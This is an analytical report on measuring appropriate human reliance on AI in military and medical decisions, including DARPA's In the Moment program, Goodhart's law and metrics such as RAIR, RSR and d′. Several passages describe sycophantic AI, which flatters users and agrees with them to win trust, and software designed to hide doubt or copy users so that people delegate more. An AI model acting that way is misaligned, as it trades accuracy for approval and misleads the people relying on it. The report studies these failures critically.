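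People may also judge humans and machines by different evidence. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 laypeople imagine they were patients and watch a technician perform an ultrasound scan, sometimes with an AI that corrected mistakes. The technician's errors lowered trust in the technician but had little effect on trust in the AI. That was fair, because the AI's corrections were right. But in a unit where software exposes people's mistakes and nobody checks the software for errors, trust could shift toward the software even if it was no more accurate than the people.

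### Deciding before seeing the advice

Having people think about a problem before they see the AI's answer can reduce over-reliance. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which steps that forced people to think reduced over-reliance. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Kim and colleagues similarly note that changing when AI help appears can improve reliance but makes a task feel more complex and demanding.

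Thinking first also takes time. An analyst preparing tomorrow's target list may have an extra two minutes for each target, but a Patriot crew with one minute to respond to a missile does not.

Answering before getting advice is not enough by itself to keep people from deferring to the machine. Participants in both the aircraft experiments and the drone simulations answered first, and many still abandoned their answers. A first answer gives people something to compare with the machine's, but it helps more if they also have a reason for it or a way to check which answer is right.

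### How better AI changes the problem

People should delegate more to AI as it improves. In the earlier jammed-sensor example, a person who was right 80% of the time did well to ignore a machine that was right only half the time. If a new version were right 90% of the time even when jammed, the person should follow it in every case. Other things equal, people do respond to such improvements. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024), studies have found that people are more willing to trust an accurate machine than an inaccurate one.

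As an AI becomes more accurate, its remaining errors become harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who checks 50 recommendations a day encounters ten errors a day if the AI is wrong 20% of the time. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the analyst encounters one error every two days, and so has less practice at recognizing errors and less reason to expect them.

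Reviewing can also become harmful even if the reviewer stays just as alert. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations, catches half of the wrong ones and overturns 5% of the right ones.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net effect of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 400 | 600 more right |
| 5% | 250 | 475 | 225 fewer right |
| 1% | 50 | 495 | 445 fewer right |

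Once the AI's error rate falls below about 9%, this reviewer does more harm than good. That may partly explain why people made results worse in experiments where the AI was stronger.

The table treats all mistakes as equal. The review may be worth keeping if the reviewer's corrections prevent strikes on civilians and the errors they introduce delay strikes on valid targets. At a 1% error rate, the review breaks even if each corrected error matters about ten times as much as each introduced error.

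A less vigilant reviewer with a better AI can be safer overall. In 10,000 decisions, a reviewer who catches half the errors of an AI that is wrong 20% of the time misses 1,000, while a reviewer who catches only a tenth of the errors of an AI that is wrong 1% of the time misses 90. But if the better AI is also faster and leads a unit to make ten times as many decisions, the second reviewer misses 900 errors, almost as many as the first.

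Reviewers may help more by concentrating on cases where the AI is likely to fail, such as when sensors are jammed or a target is unlike those in its training data. They would then see more errors per case and overturn fewer correct answers. To do this, they need to know the AI's accuracy in each kind of case, not just its overall accuracy.

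## How does a target for delegation change what gets researched?

Reviewers can concentrate on the cases an AI tends to get wrong only if researchers have identified those cases. A program that judges its teams by how much people delegate gives the teams little reason to look for them. In DARPA's triage program, In the Moment, the interest in delegation shaped which designs teams could propose, what a follow-on competition funded and which results researchers reported. It is harder to show what the same teams would have done under a different target.

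### From the solicitation to the published papers

The Defense Sciences Office narrowed the research before anyone ran an experiment by excluding approaches that need a person in or on the loop. This rule would allow software that ranks casualties by itself but exclude software that warns a medic who has overlooked internal bleeding and leaves the decision to the medic, even if the warning system would save more lives. The office also excluded approaches that apply only to human decision-making, which would rule out a better way to train medics.

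The rule is sensible because the office wanted to learn whether software's resemblance to trusted people could justify letting it decide alone, and a person correcting the software during the test would obscure the answer. Other DARPA programs fund software that works alongside people. But DARPA reported in 2023 that Turek expected In the Moment's research to also support semi-automated systems, in which people can override the algorithm. A program that tests algorithms without an override can't show whether medics would override them in the right cases.

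The office also simplified the algorithms' task by excluding work on sensing and perception and having the testing team supply the facts of each scenario in machine-readable form. Tests with incomplete information were optional and separate from the main evaluation. The office called algorithms that can cope with imperfect information "more desirable", but a team that built software to notice a missing vital sign would gain little on the delegation measure.

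Bidders for the measurement work had to explain how they would make their alignment score correlate with human trust. An attribute that improved triage decisions but had no effect on trust would have been of little use to them.

DARPA applied a similar filter in August 2025, when it invited small businesses to bid on *Predictive Psychological Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM)*, a research topic supporting its In the Moment program. It asked them to find the attributes that drive people's willingness to delegate to an algorithm or another person. Bidders needed a framework from earlier research, and this requirement favored people who already studied such attributes.

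DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* told bidders that a key criterion would be whether a firm's model predicts trust, and that the agency was not looking for AI trained to perform competently where there is a clear right or wrong answer. One person asked whether DARPA would accept research on helping people make the right decision more often, and in time, under the stress of combat. Officials did not refuse, but replied that they wanted attributes or other models "predictive of trust in and delegation of difficult decisions to AI", and called the topic a competition of ideas.

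A model that predicts trust could be used to identify medics who are likely to trust a machine too much, not only to raise trust, and DARPA listed better human decision-making among the topic's aims. But CoVar (2026), a company that won a contract under the topic, announced that it would look for "trust-building factors" that reduce friction between people and AI, and linked its work to faster adoption. Meanwhile, under its FACT program, DARPA pays other researchers to add friction so that people will stop and check.

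McVay and colleagues presented tests of the triage software that measured alignment, trust and delegation, but not how the patients would have fared. They also ran a virtual-reality triage exercise, in which attributes they had measured beforehand predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they tagged them. Researchers could check whether a tag was right by comparing it with the simulated casualty's injuries, but for this exercise the presentation covered only whether attributes predicted behavior.

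Kitware and its university partners have produced 60 publications related to the program, many of them on the general problem of fitting AI to people with different values. One of these, *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how accurately a model matches a target profile. It used a public dataset in which people had rated AI answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each attribute has five possible levels, so a fifth of the 3,125 possible profiles call for the lowest level of correctness. Under such a profile, a model can score better by choosing the less correct answer. This is a fair way to test steering, because a working method must be able to lower an attribute as well as raise it, but a model's score for matching a profile is weak evidence of whether its answers are right.

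Program money also supported *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which applied the idea to health insurance, where researchers can check afterward what a choice cost.

The meaning of the target has also shifted. DARPA's 85% is the share of choices in which professionals prefer an aligned algorithm to a baseline algorithm. In January 2026, Kitware described the goal as raising "the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI" from 60% to 85%, with trust as "the central metric". A commander who keeps most decisions but prefers the aligned algorithm for the rest can help meet DARPA's target but falls short of Kitware's.

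### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials try to use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), all of which could affect a target for delegation.

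The regressional variant arises because anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Suppose that

M = G + ε

where M is an algorithm's delegation score, G is the quality of its decisions, and ε is everything else that makes people delegate, such as a pleasant manner. If G and ε are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, an algorithm that scores 20 points above average will typically be only 10 points better in quality. Picking the top scorer still beats picking at random, so this effect alone doesn't make the target harmful.

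Optimizing the measure can become harmful if extreme values of ε are much more common than extreme values of G. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that M and G can then be negatively correlated among the highest scorers. A developer who searched through thousands of versions of an algorithm might end up with one that is extraordinarily likeable but no better than average. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that G and ε are independent and still found an example in which pushing the measure too far backfires. No one appears to have measured how ε behaves for military AI, so the size of this danger is unknown.

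In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range no longer holds at the extremes. A medic may reasonably prefer software that shares most of their priorities. Software that always chooses as the medic would can save time, but it will never correct the medic's mistakes.

The causal variant concerns how someone raises the measure. People usually delegate more to machines that perform well, so delegation is some evidence of performance. If a developer raises delegation by changing the interface without changing the machine's decisions, delegation stops being evidence of performance, just as grades stop measuring learning when a teacher alters them.

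Finally, people may respond to a target in ways that serve their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In DARPA's In the Moment program, the algorithm teams supply the baseline that their own aligned software must beat, so a weak baseline would help them. There is no public sign that any team exploited this, and DARPA makes it harder by using a separate testing team.

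### A careful crew that scores worse

Suppose a crew and an AI judge the same 100 cases, each with one right option and one wrong one. Both are right in 74 cases, only the AI in 16, only the crew in 6, and neither in 4. The crew alone would get 80 right and the AI alone would get 90.

The crew and the AI disagree in 22 cases. A careful crew looks at these again and switches to the AI's answer in 14 of the 16 cases where the AI is right, and keeps its own answer in 4 of the 6 where the AI is wrong.

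| What the crew does | Final decisions that match the AI's | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps its own answer | 78 | 80 |
| Checks each disagreement carefully | 94 | 92 |
| Always follows the AI | 100 | 90 |

If crews are scored on how often they match the AI, the crew that always follows the AI ranks first, even though the careful crew makes two more right decisions. The careful crew catches four of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules the AI twice.

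Over most of the range, decisions improve as the target rises. The careful crew has 16 more matches and 12 more right decisions than a crew that never listens. Only the last six matches make decisions worse, because the AI is wrong in four of those cases. A target of 90% would therefore do no damage here, but 95% would push the careful crew to drop a check, probably a useful one.

Counting delegated decisions would be even harder on the careful crew. It reviews every case, so it has delegated nothing.

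A developer could also reach 100 matches by building software that copies the crew's answers. The crew would never have to change its mind and would be right in only 80 cases.

In the Moment compares two algorithms and doesn't count matches, so it doesn't create this problem directly. The Pentagon's January 2026 rule, which ties AI funding partly to use, comes closer to creating it.

### Raising delegation without improving decisions

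Copying the user is one of several ways to get people to delegate more without making better decisions:

- The software can agree with its users, who may take agreement as a sign of good judgment.
- It can sound sure. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that some styles of explanation led clinicians to rely too much on AI because they inferred more certainty than was warranted.
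- It can hide doubt. A machine that reports unfamiliar conditions invites people to take over, so removing the report raises delegation where it is most dangerous.
- A commander can give operators more work. Busy people monitor automation less closely, and Strong and colleagues also link over-reliance to time pressure.
- Designers can make acceptance the default. If a machine acts unless someone objects within ten seconds, a distracted operator counts as having agreed.

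Agreement matters especially here because In the Moment tunes software to choose as its users would. AI researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which tended to take their side in one group but not in the other. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people also rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality.

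In another of the experiments, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. This made no significant difference to how much the reply swayed them. So even though In the Moment hides whether a person or a machine made a decision, people may still favor decision-makers that agree with them.

People also choose agreeable AI when they can compare it with alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. Afterward, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

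Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared trust with accuracy. They gave the same model different instructions and tested each version against a simulated user who kept pushing a wrong answer. A version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with the different versions, they rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73 out of 5 and in the ordinary model at 4.26.

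Participants may have trusted the accurate version less because of its tone, which the instructions changed along with how often it agreed. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and trust on different tasks, so the participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. Making the model more agreeable than usual did not increase trust further, perhaps because the ordinary model was already agreeable.

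Flattery can also backfire. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agreement combined with a very friendly manner lowered trust because people found it inauthentic. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants most often sought advice from the chatbot that recommended against the option their values favored. A developer who wanted more delegation would therefore look for the level of agreement that increases delegation most, which may be well below the maximum.

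These experiments studied civilians discussing personal conflicts and opinions, and medics may respond differently. In the Moment's software also follows a profile that researchers measured beforehand rather than flattering anyone, and agreeing with the medic is not an error when a case has no right answer. Still, some of the medics' 85% preference for aligned software may come from the same liking for agreement, which the program's measure can't distinguish from a sound judgment that the software decides well.

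### The case for measuring delegation

Measuring delegation can reveal under-reliance, which also does harm. Strong and colleagues found studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts, and others in which trust fell sharply after an AI made mistakes, even though it was performing within the expected range. DARPA's small-business topic describes medics in a mass-casualty event who are overwhelmed but have no basis for deciding whether to hand work to a machine. Research on what makes people willing to delegate could save lives in such an event.

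Delegation can also be a good sign of quality. West Point cadets, for example, followed well-tested advisers more often than advisers still in testing. The crew in the example above beats the AI only because it is careful. A crew that switched in 12 of the 16 cases and kept its own answer in 3 of the 6 would get 89 right, one fewer than if it always followed the AI. Experiments suggest that such crews are common when the AI is better at the task. Even for the careful crew, two more right decisions in 100 may not justify the time spent checking while casualties wait.

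In the Moment's blinded test also prevents several of the tricks listed above. Participants compare decisions without knowing who made them, so a contractor can't win them over with a famous name. They also have no other work to distract them, and their silence doesn't count as consent. The main trick the test doesn't prevent is agreeing with participants, because they can see agreement in the decisions themselves.

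### Did the target cause the change?

The evidence that a delegation target changes research comes mostly from program documents and from reasoning about incentives. The office might have banned designs that need a person in the loop even without a numerical target, because the ban follows from DARPA's aim of taking people off the loop. The small-business topic shows that interest in predicting trust outlasted the original solicitation, but the same officials might have pursued it without a numerical target too. McVay and colleagues' interests also extend beyond delegation, since their list of possible future projects includes AI that helps decision-makers understand the trade-offs between their options.

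There is even less evidence about whole research portfolios. CSET counted how often the word "trust" appeared in 2020 budget documents but did not record how programs measured success. No study appears to compare what teams propose and publish under a delegation target with what similar teams propose and publish without one.

Healthcare offers a rough comparison, since hospitals and universities study AI for many reasons and have no common target for delegation. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behavior and only 6 tested calibration, meaning whether trust matched the AI's competence. Some studies used more than one method. Researchers evidently neglect calibration even without a delegation target, perhaps because a questionnaire is cheaper to run than a test with known right answers. A target like DARPA's may therefore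 reinforce this existing neglect.

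## Which measures reward appropriate reliance?

A measure of reliance works well if a crew can raise its score only by making better decisions. A crew can raise counts of users or delegated decisions without making better decisions. Better measures usually also require knowing which decision was right and what the person would have decided without the machine.

### A rule for delegating

The basic rule is to delegate a decision when the machine's expected loss is lower than the person's, including the cost of any delay:

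E[L_machine | x] + D_machine(x) < E[L_person | x] + D_person(x)

L is the harm from a wrong decision, D is the harm from the time the decision takes, and x is everything people can observe before choosing whether to delegate. E[L | x] is the average of L across all situations that look the same to them.

Suppose an air-defense crew misjudges 5% of radar tracks, its software misjudges 10%, and each mistake counts as a loss of 100 points. When the track may be a ballistic missile, waiting for the crew adds an average loss of 8 points because the missile sometimes lands first. The crew's expected loss is then 13 points and the software's is 10, so the crew should delegate. When the track is a slow aircraft 100 miles away, waiting adds almost no loss. The crew's expected loss is then about 5 points, so it should keep the decision.

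*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a mathematical version of this rule that leaves out the cost of delay. In its model, people can't distinguish every situation, so they hand over a whole group of similar-looking cases if the machine does better on average across the group. The most accurate machine is therefore not always the best one to delegate to.

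In a made-up example, half of a medic's patients have routine injuries and half have unusual ones. The medic decides correctly for 85% of the routine patients and 93% of the unusual ones, and can tell the groups apart.

| | Right on routine injuries | Right on unusual injuries | Software alone | Medic delegates by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 91.5% |
| Software B | 97% | 60% | 78.5% | 95% |

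Software B is much worse by itself but makes a better partner, because the medic delegates only the routine cases to it. If the medic couldn't tell which cases were routine, B would be useless, since its overall accuracy is below the medic's 89%. Greenwood and colleagues proved that the best machine to delegate to can be a better partner than the best standalone machine by an arbitrarily large margin.

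The rule also requires comparing the AI with the best available alternative, which may be a person advised by the AI. In the 100-case example from the previous section, the AI alone makes 90 right decisions and the crew alone makes 80, but the careful crew makes 92 with the AI's advice. Getting those two extra decisions right requires a second look at 22 cases, so reviewing is worthwhile only if avoiding one wrong decision outweighs the burden of 11 second looks.

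Anyone who wants more delegation can abuse the rule by grouping cases in ways that favor the machine. In the earlier jammed-sensor example, the person should keep the jammed cases, but averaging them with the rest makes it seem that the machine should handle everything. The rule also depends on a record of performance in similar conditions, which may not exist when an enemy tries something new.

### Two rates that need a first answer

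When a machine only gives advice, researchers can check whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two rates for this. To measure them, researchers have each person answer alone, see the advice and then answer again.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = initial errors corrected after right advice ÷ all initial errors followed by right advice

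Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Both rates exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. In the 100-case example, that leaves 16 cases where only the AI is right and six where only the crew is right.

| | Crew that never listens | Careful crew | Crew that always follows |
|---|---|---|---|
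| Final decisions that match the AI's | 78% | 94% | 100% |
| Right advice followed, counting all cases | 74 of 90 (82%) | 88 of 90 (98%) | 90 of 90 (100%) |
| Wrong advice rejected, counting all cases | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 of 10 |
| RAIR | 0 of 16 | 14 of 16 (88%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| RSR | 6 of 6 (100%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0 of 6 |
| Right decisions when the two first disagree | 6 of 22 (27%) | 18 of 22 (82%) | 16 of 22 (73%) |
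| Right decisions overall | 80 | 92 | 90 |

The crew that never listens to the AI shows why the first answer matters. When all cases are counted, the crew appears to follow 82% of the AI's correct advice, but it had already reached those answers itself. Its RAIR is zero because it ignored the AI.

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten judged reliance from final decisions across all cases and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Eight studies also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the advice was right.

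A program needs both RAIR and RSR because a change can improve one while harming the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people corrected more of their errors (higher RAIR) when explanations included examples than when they only listed the features behind the AI's answer. But people who saw examples also abandoned more of their right answers (lower RSR) than people who got no explanation.

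Combining the rates into one number can create new problems. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the share of right advice people accept by the share of wrong advice they accept. The careful crew scores 2.6 (0.875 ÷ 0.333) and the crew that always follows the advice scores 1, so the ratio ranks them correctly. But a crew that accepted one piece of right advice and rejected everything else would have an infinite score, even though it made only 81 right decisions.

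People can also manipulate their first answers. Suppose the careful crew deliberately enters the wrong answer in 20 easy cases and then "corrects" itself when the AI gives the right one. Its RAIR rises from 88% to 94% (34 of 36), but its final decisions are no better. Rewarding accuracy in both first and final answers would discourage this.

The bigger limitation is time. An analyst preparing tomorrow's targets can record an answer before seeing the AI's, but an air-defense crew with a minute to act may not be able to. Researchers can instead compare crews that have the AI with similar crews that don't. This shows whether the AI improves decisions on average, but not which right answers people abandoned because of it.

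### Is the team better than its members?

The simplest test of a team is whether it beats both the person and the machine working alone. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance this way:

team accuracy > max(person's accuracy, machine's accuracy)

In the 100-case example, a crew must make more than 90 right decisions to pass. The careful crew passes with 92, and the crew that always follows the AI fails because it only matches the AI's 90.

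Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance is too strict when nobody could detect the machine's errors. If a machine is right 90% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and the machine's errors look exactly like its successes, the person should follow every recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues recommend the same policy for random errors. Yet the resulting team can only equal the machine, so under their definition the person's reliance would not count as appropriate.

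A second baseline is the score a crew would get if it chose the right answer whenever either the crew or the AI had it. In the example, that score is 96, because the crew and the AI are both wrong in only four cases. The careful crew therefore achieves two of the six right decisions possible beyond the AI's 90.

Reaching 96 may require hindsight. In the jammed-sensor example, a person who follows the machine only when the sensors are clear gets 92 right, the best anyone could expect from the information available. If the person and the machine make errors independently, picking whichever was right every time would give about 97. A program that used 97 as the standard would count five unavoidable errors against the person.

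*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with another way to combine people and machines, in which a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This method was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, which included skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

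The independent method was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A military program might still prefer advice if the AI's errors were especially dangerous, since average accuracy would not reflect that danger.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Schemmer and colleagues tested people on fake hotel reviews with an AI that was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This gave people many chances to reject bad advice, but it made the team's accuracy in the test weak evidence of its accuracy in ordinary use. RAIR and RSR are more useful in such a test because they measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. They may still change in the field, where errors are rarer and people may stop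 looking for them.

### Judgment and leaning

A crew might accept more right advice because it has become better at recognizing it, or because it has started to accept more advice of every kind. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study how well observers pick out a faint signal from noise, separates the two. Berger and colleagues apply it to cases in which a person first disagrees with the AI. H is the share of right advice that the person accepts, which equals RAIR, and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, which equals 1 − RSR. Then:

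d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The number d′ measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong, and zero means they can't. The number c measures their general leaning, and is negative if they tend to accept advice and positive if they tend to reject it.

The formulas don't work for the crew that always follows the AI, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds half a case to each count and one case to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. With it, the careful crew has a d′ of 1.4 and a c of −0.3, which means fairly good judgment and a slight tendency to accept. The crew that always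 follows has a d′ of 0.4 and a c of −1.7.

The d′ of 0.4 is an artifact, since a crew that accepts everything has shown no ability to tell good advice from bad. The example has 16 cases of right advice and only six of wrong advice, so the correction changes the two rates by different amounts. Researchers should therefore publish the counts along with d′.

In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people who disagreed with the AI accepted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4, meaning people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.6, meaning they leaned toward rejecting it. In every 100 cases, the AI contradicted the person in 34 and was right in 21 of those. People decided about 17 or 18 of the 34 correctly, fewer than the 21 they would have got right by always following the AI. A program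 to increase reliance would have helped them without improving their judgment.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a change in people's overall tendency to accept AI advice could be mistaken for better judgment. Adding explanations to the advice raised the measured rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not clearly increase acceptance of right advice more than of wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart.

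A low d′ may not be the person's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed interfaces, too little time, lapses in attention and gaps in training among the things that keep people from noticing signs of a problem. If a display doesn't show that the sensors are jammed, more careful operators may do no better.

### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

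Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar distinction but express it in lost performance. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then calculate four scores:

- B is the person's actual score with the AI's advice.
- R₀ is the better of the scores from always following the AI and always following the person's first answer.
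- R is the best score from choosing between the two answers case by case.
- Rᵐ is the best score available to someone who accepts the AI's answer as often as the person did, but in the most suitable cases.

The distance from R₀ to R is the most that good judgment could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

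| | Careful crew | Crew that always follows |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the crew goes with the AI | 16 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Actual score (B) | 92 | 90 |
| Best score at that reliance level (Rᵐ) | 96 | 90 |
| Reliance loss | 0% | 100% |
| Discrimination loss | 67% | 0% |

The careful crew accepts the AI's answer in 16 of the 22 disagreements, which is exactly how often the AI is right. But it accepts two wrong answers and rejects two right ones, so all of its loss comes from failing to tell cases apart. The crew that always follows the AI loses only by accepting too often. Its discrimination loss of zero doesn't show good judgment, because a crew that accepts every answer never chooses between cases.

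Lowering a crew's reliance on the AI helps only if the crew has some way to tell which recommendations to reject. If the second crew accepted 16 recommendations picked at random, it would have the ideal reliance level but make only about 87 right decisions, three fewer than before.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered questions from the law-school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much. Guo's team confirmed that people accepted the AI's answers too often, but found that this hurt their performance only slightly. Their performance suffered mostly because they accepted the AI's answers on the wrong questions, so they needed help recognizing when it was likely to fail.

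This framework also distinguishes serious errors from close calls. If the person and the AI are almost equally likely to be right, choosing the worse one does little harm, and the calculation gives that choice little weight. Counting every such choice as a full error would exaggerate the harm.

The main difficulty is estimating R. When every case is different, researchers can calculate the best choice only in hindsight, which sets the standard too high. Guo and colleagues treated this hindsight estimate as an upper bound and got a lower bound by grouping similar cases and finding the best policy for each group. They used the upper bound in their main analyses and checked that the lower bound supported the same conclusions.

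### When some errors cost more

All the scores so far for the 100-case example treat errors as equally serious. To see why severity matters, suppose the crew is deciding whether to fire. In all 22 disagreements, the AI recommends firing and the crew's first answer is to hold fire. The crew misses a threat if it holds fire when the AI is right, and hits a friendly aircraft if it fires when the AI is wrong.

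The table below shows the points each crew loses, leaving out the four errors that all the crews share.

| | Missed threats | Wrongful engagements | Both cost 1 point | Wrongful engagement costs 10, missed threat 1 | Missed threat costs 10, wrongful engagement 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew that never listens | 16 | 0 | 16 | **16** | 160 |
| Careful crew | 2 | 2 | **4** | 22 | 22 |
| Crew that always follows | 0 | 6 | 6 | 60 | **6** |

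Each crew does best under one weighting of the two errors. The crew that ignores the AI has the lowest accuracy but does the least harm if hitting a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as missing a threat. The crew that always follows the AI does best if missing a threat is ten times as bad as hitting a friendly aircraft, as it might be for a ship under missile attack.

A crew that knows the costs can adjust how readily it accepts advice. If W is the cost of a wrongful engagement, M is the cost of a missed threat and p is the chance that the AI is right, the crew should fire when:

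p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful engagement and a missed threat are equally bad, the crew should fire if the AI is more likely right than wrong. If a wrongful engagement is ten times as bad, the crew should fire only if the AI has more than a 91% chance of being right. If a missed threat is ten times as bad, a 9% chance is enough. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) similarly uses the payoffs for right and wrong answers to find the best threshold in signal detection. Changing the threshold changes c but not d′, because the crew gets no better at telling good advice from bad.

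A fixed target for reliance can't be right in every situation, because the right amount depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the example, the AI is right in 73% of disagreements. A crew that could learn nothing more about a case should therefore accept all the advice when both kinds of error are equally harmful, and reject all of it when a wrongful engagement is ten times as harmful as the other error.

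The weakness of weighting errors by severity is that someone has to choose the weights. People disagree about how many missed threats are as bad as one friendly aircraft shot down, and a program that chose its weights after seeing the results could make almost any crew look good. Publishing the number of each kind of error lets others apply their own weights.

### Does trust track performance over time?

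Researchers can measure calibrated trust by asking people how likely the machine is to be right in each case, then checking the answers. A standard method is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the person gave, and o is 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and people who want a low score do best by giving their honest estimate.

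In the jammed-sensor example, a person who always answers 86%, the machine's overall accuracy, is correct on average but gets a Brier score of 0.12. A person who answers 95% when the sensors are clear and 50% when they are jammed gets a better score, 0.09. The score therefore rewards both accurate average trust and what Lee and See call resolution. A general question such as "How much do you trust this system?" can't distinguish the two people.

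None of the six studies reviewed by Fike and colleagues appears to have used a formal analysis of this kind. Probability estimates are also a limited measure, because people may not act on what they say. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reports of how much they relied on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. People who used the underlying evidence more also tended to report relying on the AI less, so a program that aimed for high reported reliance could discourage people from checking the evidence.

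A single test can also miss how people change as they get used to a machine. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that compare the quality of decisions at the same point in time. As an invented example, suppose a careful crew gradually stops checking. It would make 80 right decisions if it had never used the AI, 92 if it were using the AI for the first time, 90 if it had used the AI for six months, and 74 if the AI were taken away after those six months.

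| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | 92 − 80 = +12 |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | 90 − 92 = −2 |
| Global | Long use against no use | 90 − 80 = +10 |
| Skilling | AI removed after long use against no use | 74 − 80 = −6 |

The global effect equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. A program that measured only the global effect would see a large benefit and miss the loss of vigilance and skill. The skilling effect matters especially for armed forces, because an enemy may jam the network or destroy the computers that a unit depends on. The skilling effect can also be positive if people learn from the machine.

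Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behavior over time. Their definitions assume the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. Since the Pentagon wants to field new commercial models soon after their release, researchers would need to measure reliance again after major updates.

### Decisions with no agreed answer

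The measures above require a right answer, or at least agreement on how bad an outcome is. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly studied appropriate reliance in tasks with a fixed right answer and a simple choice to accept or reject advice. Some triage and command decisions have no fixed right answer because they depend on values.

Many of those decisions still involve facts that researchers can score separately, such as whether a patient is bleeding internally. Yan and colleagues combined physicians' preferences with known facts, counting it as over-reliance when physicians ranked a wrong answer first and as aversion when they ranked a right answer low. A program that measures which algorithm medics prefer could do the same for any part of a scenario that has a right answer.

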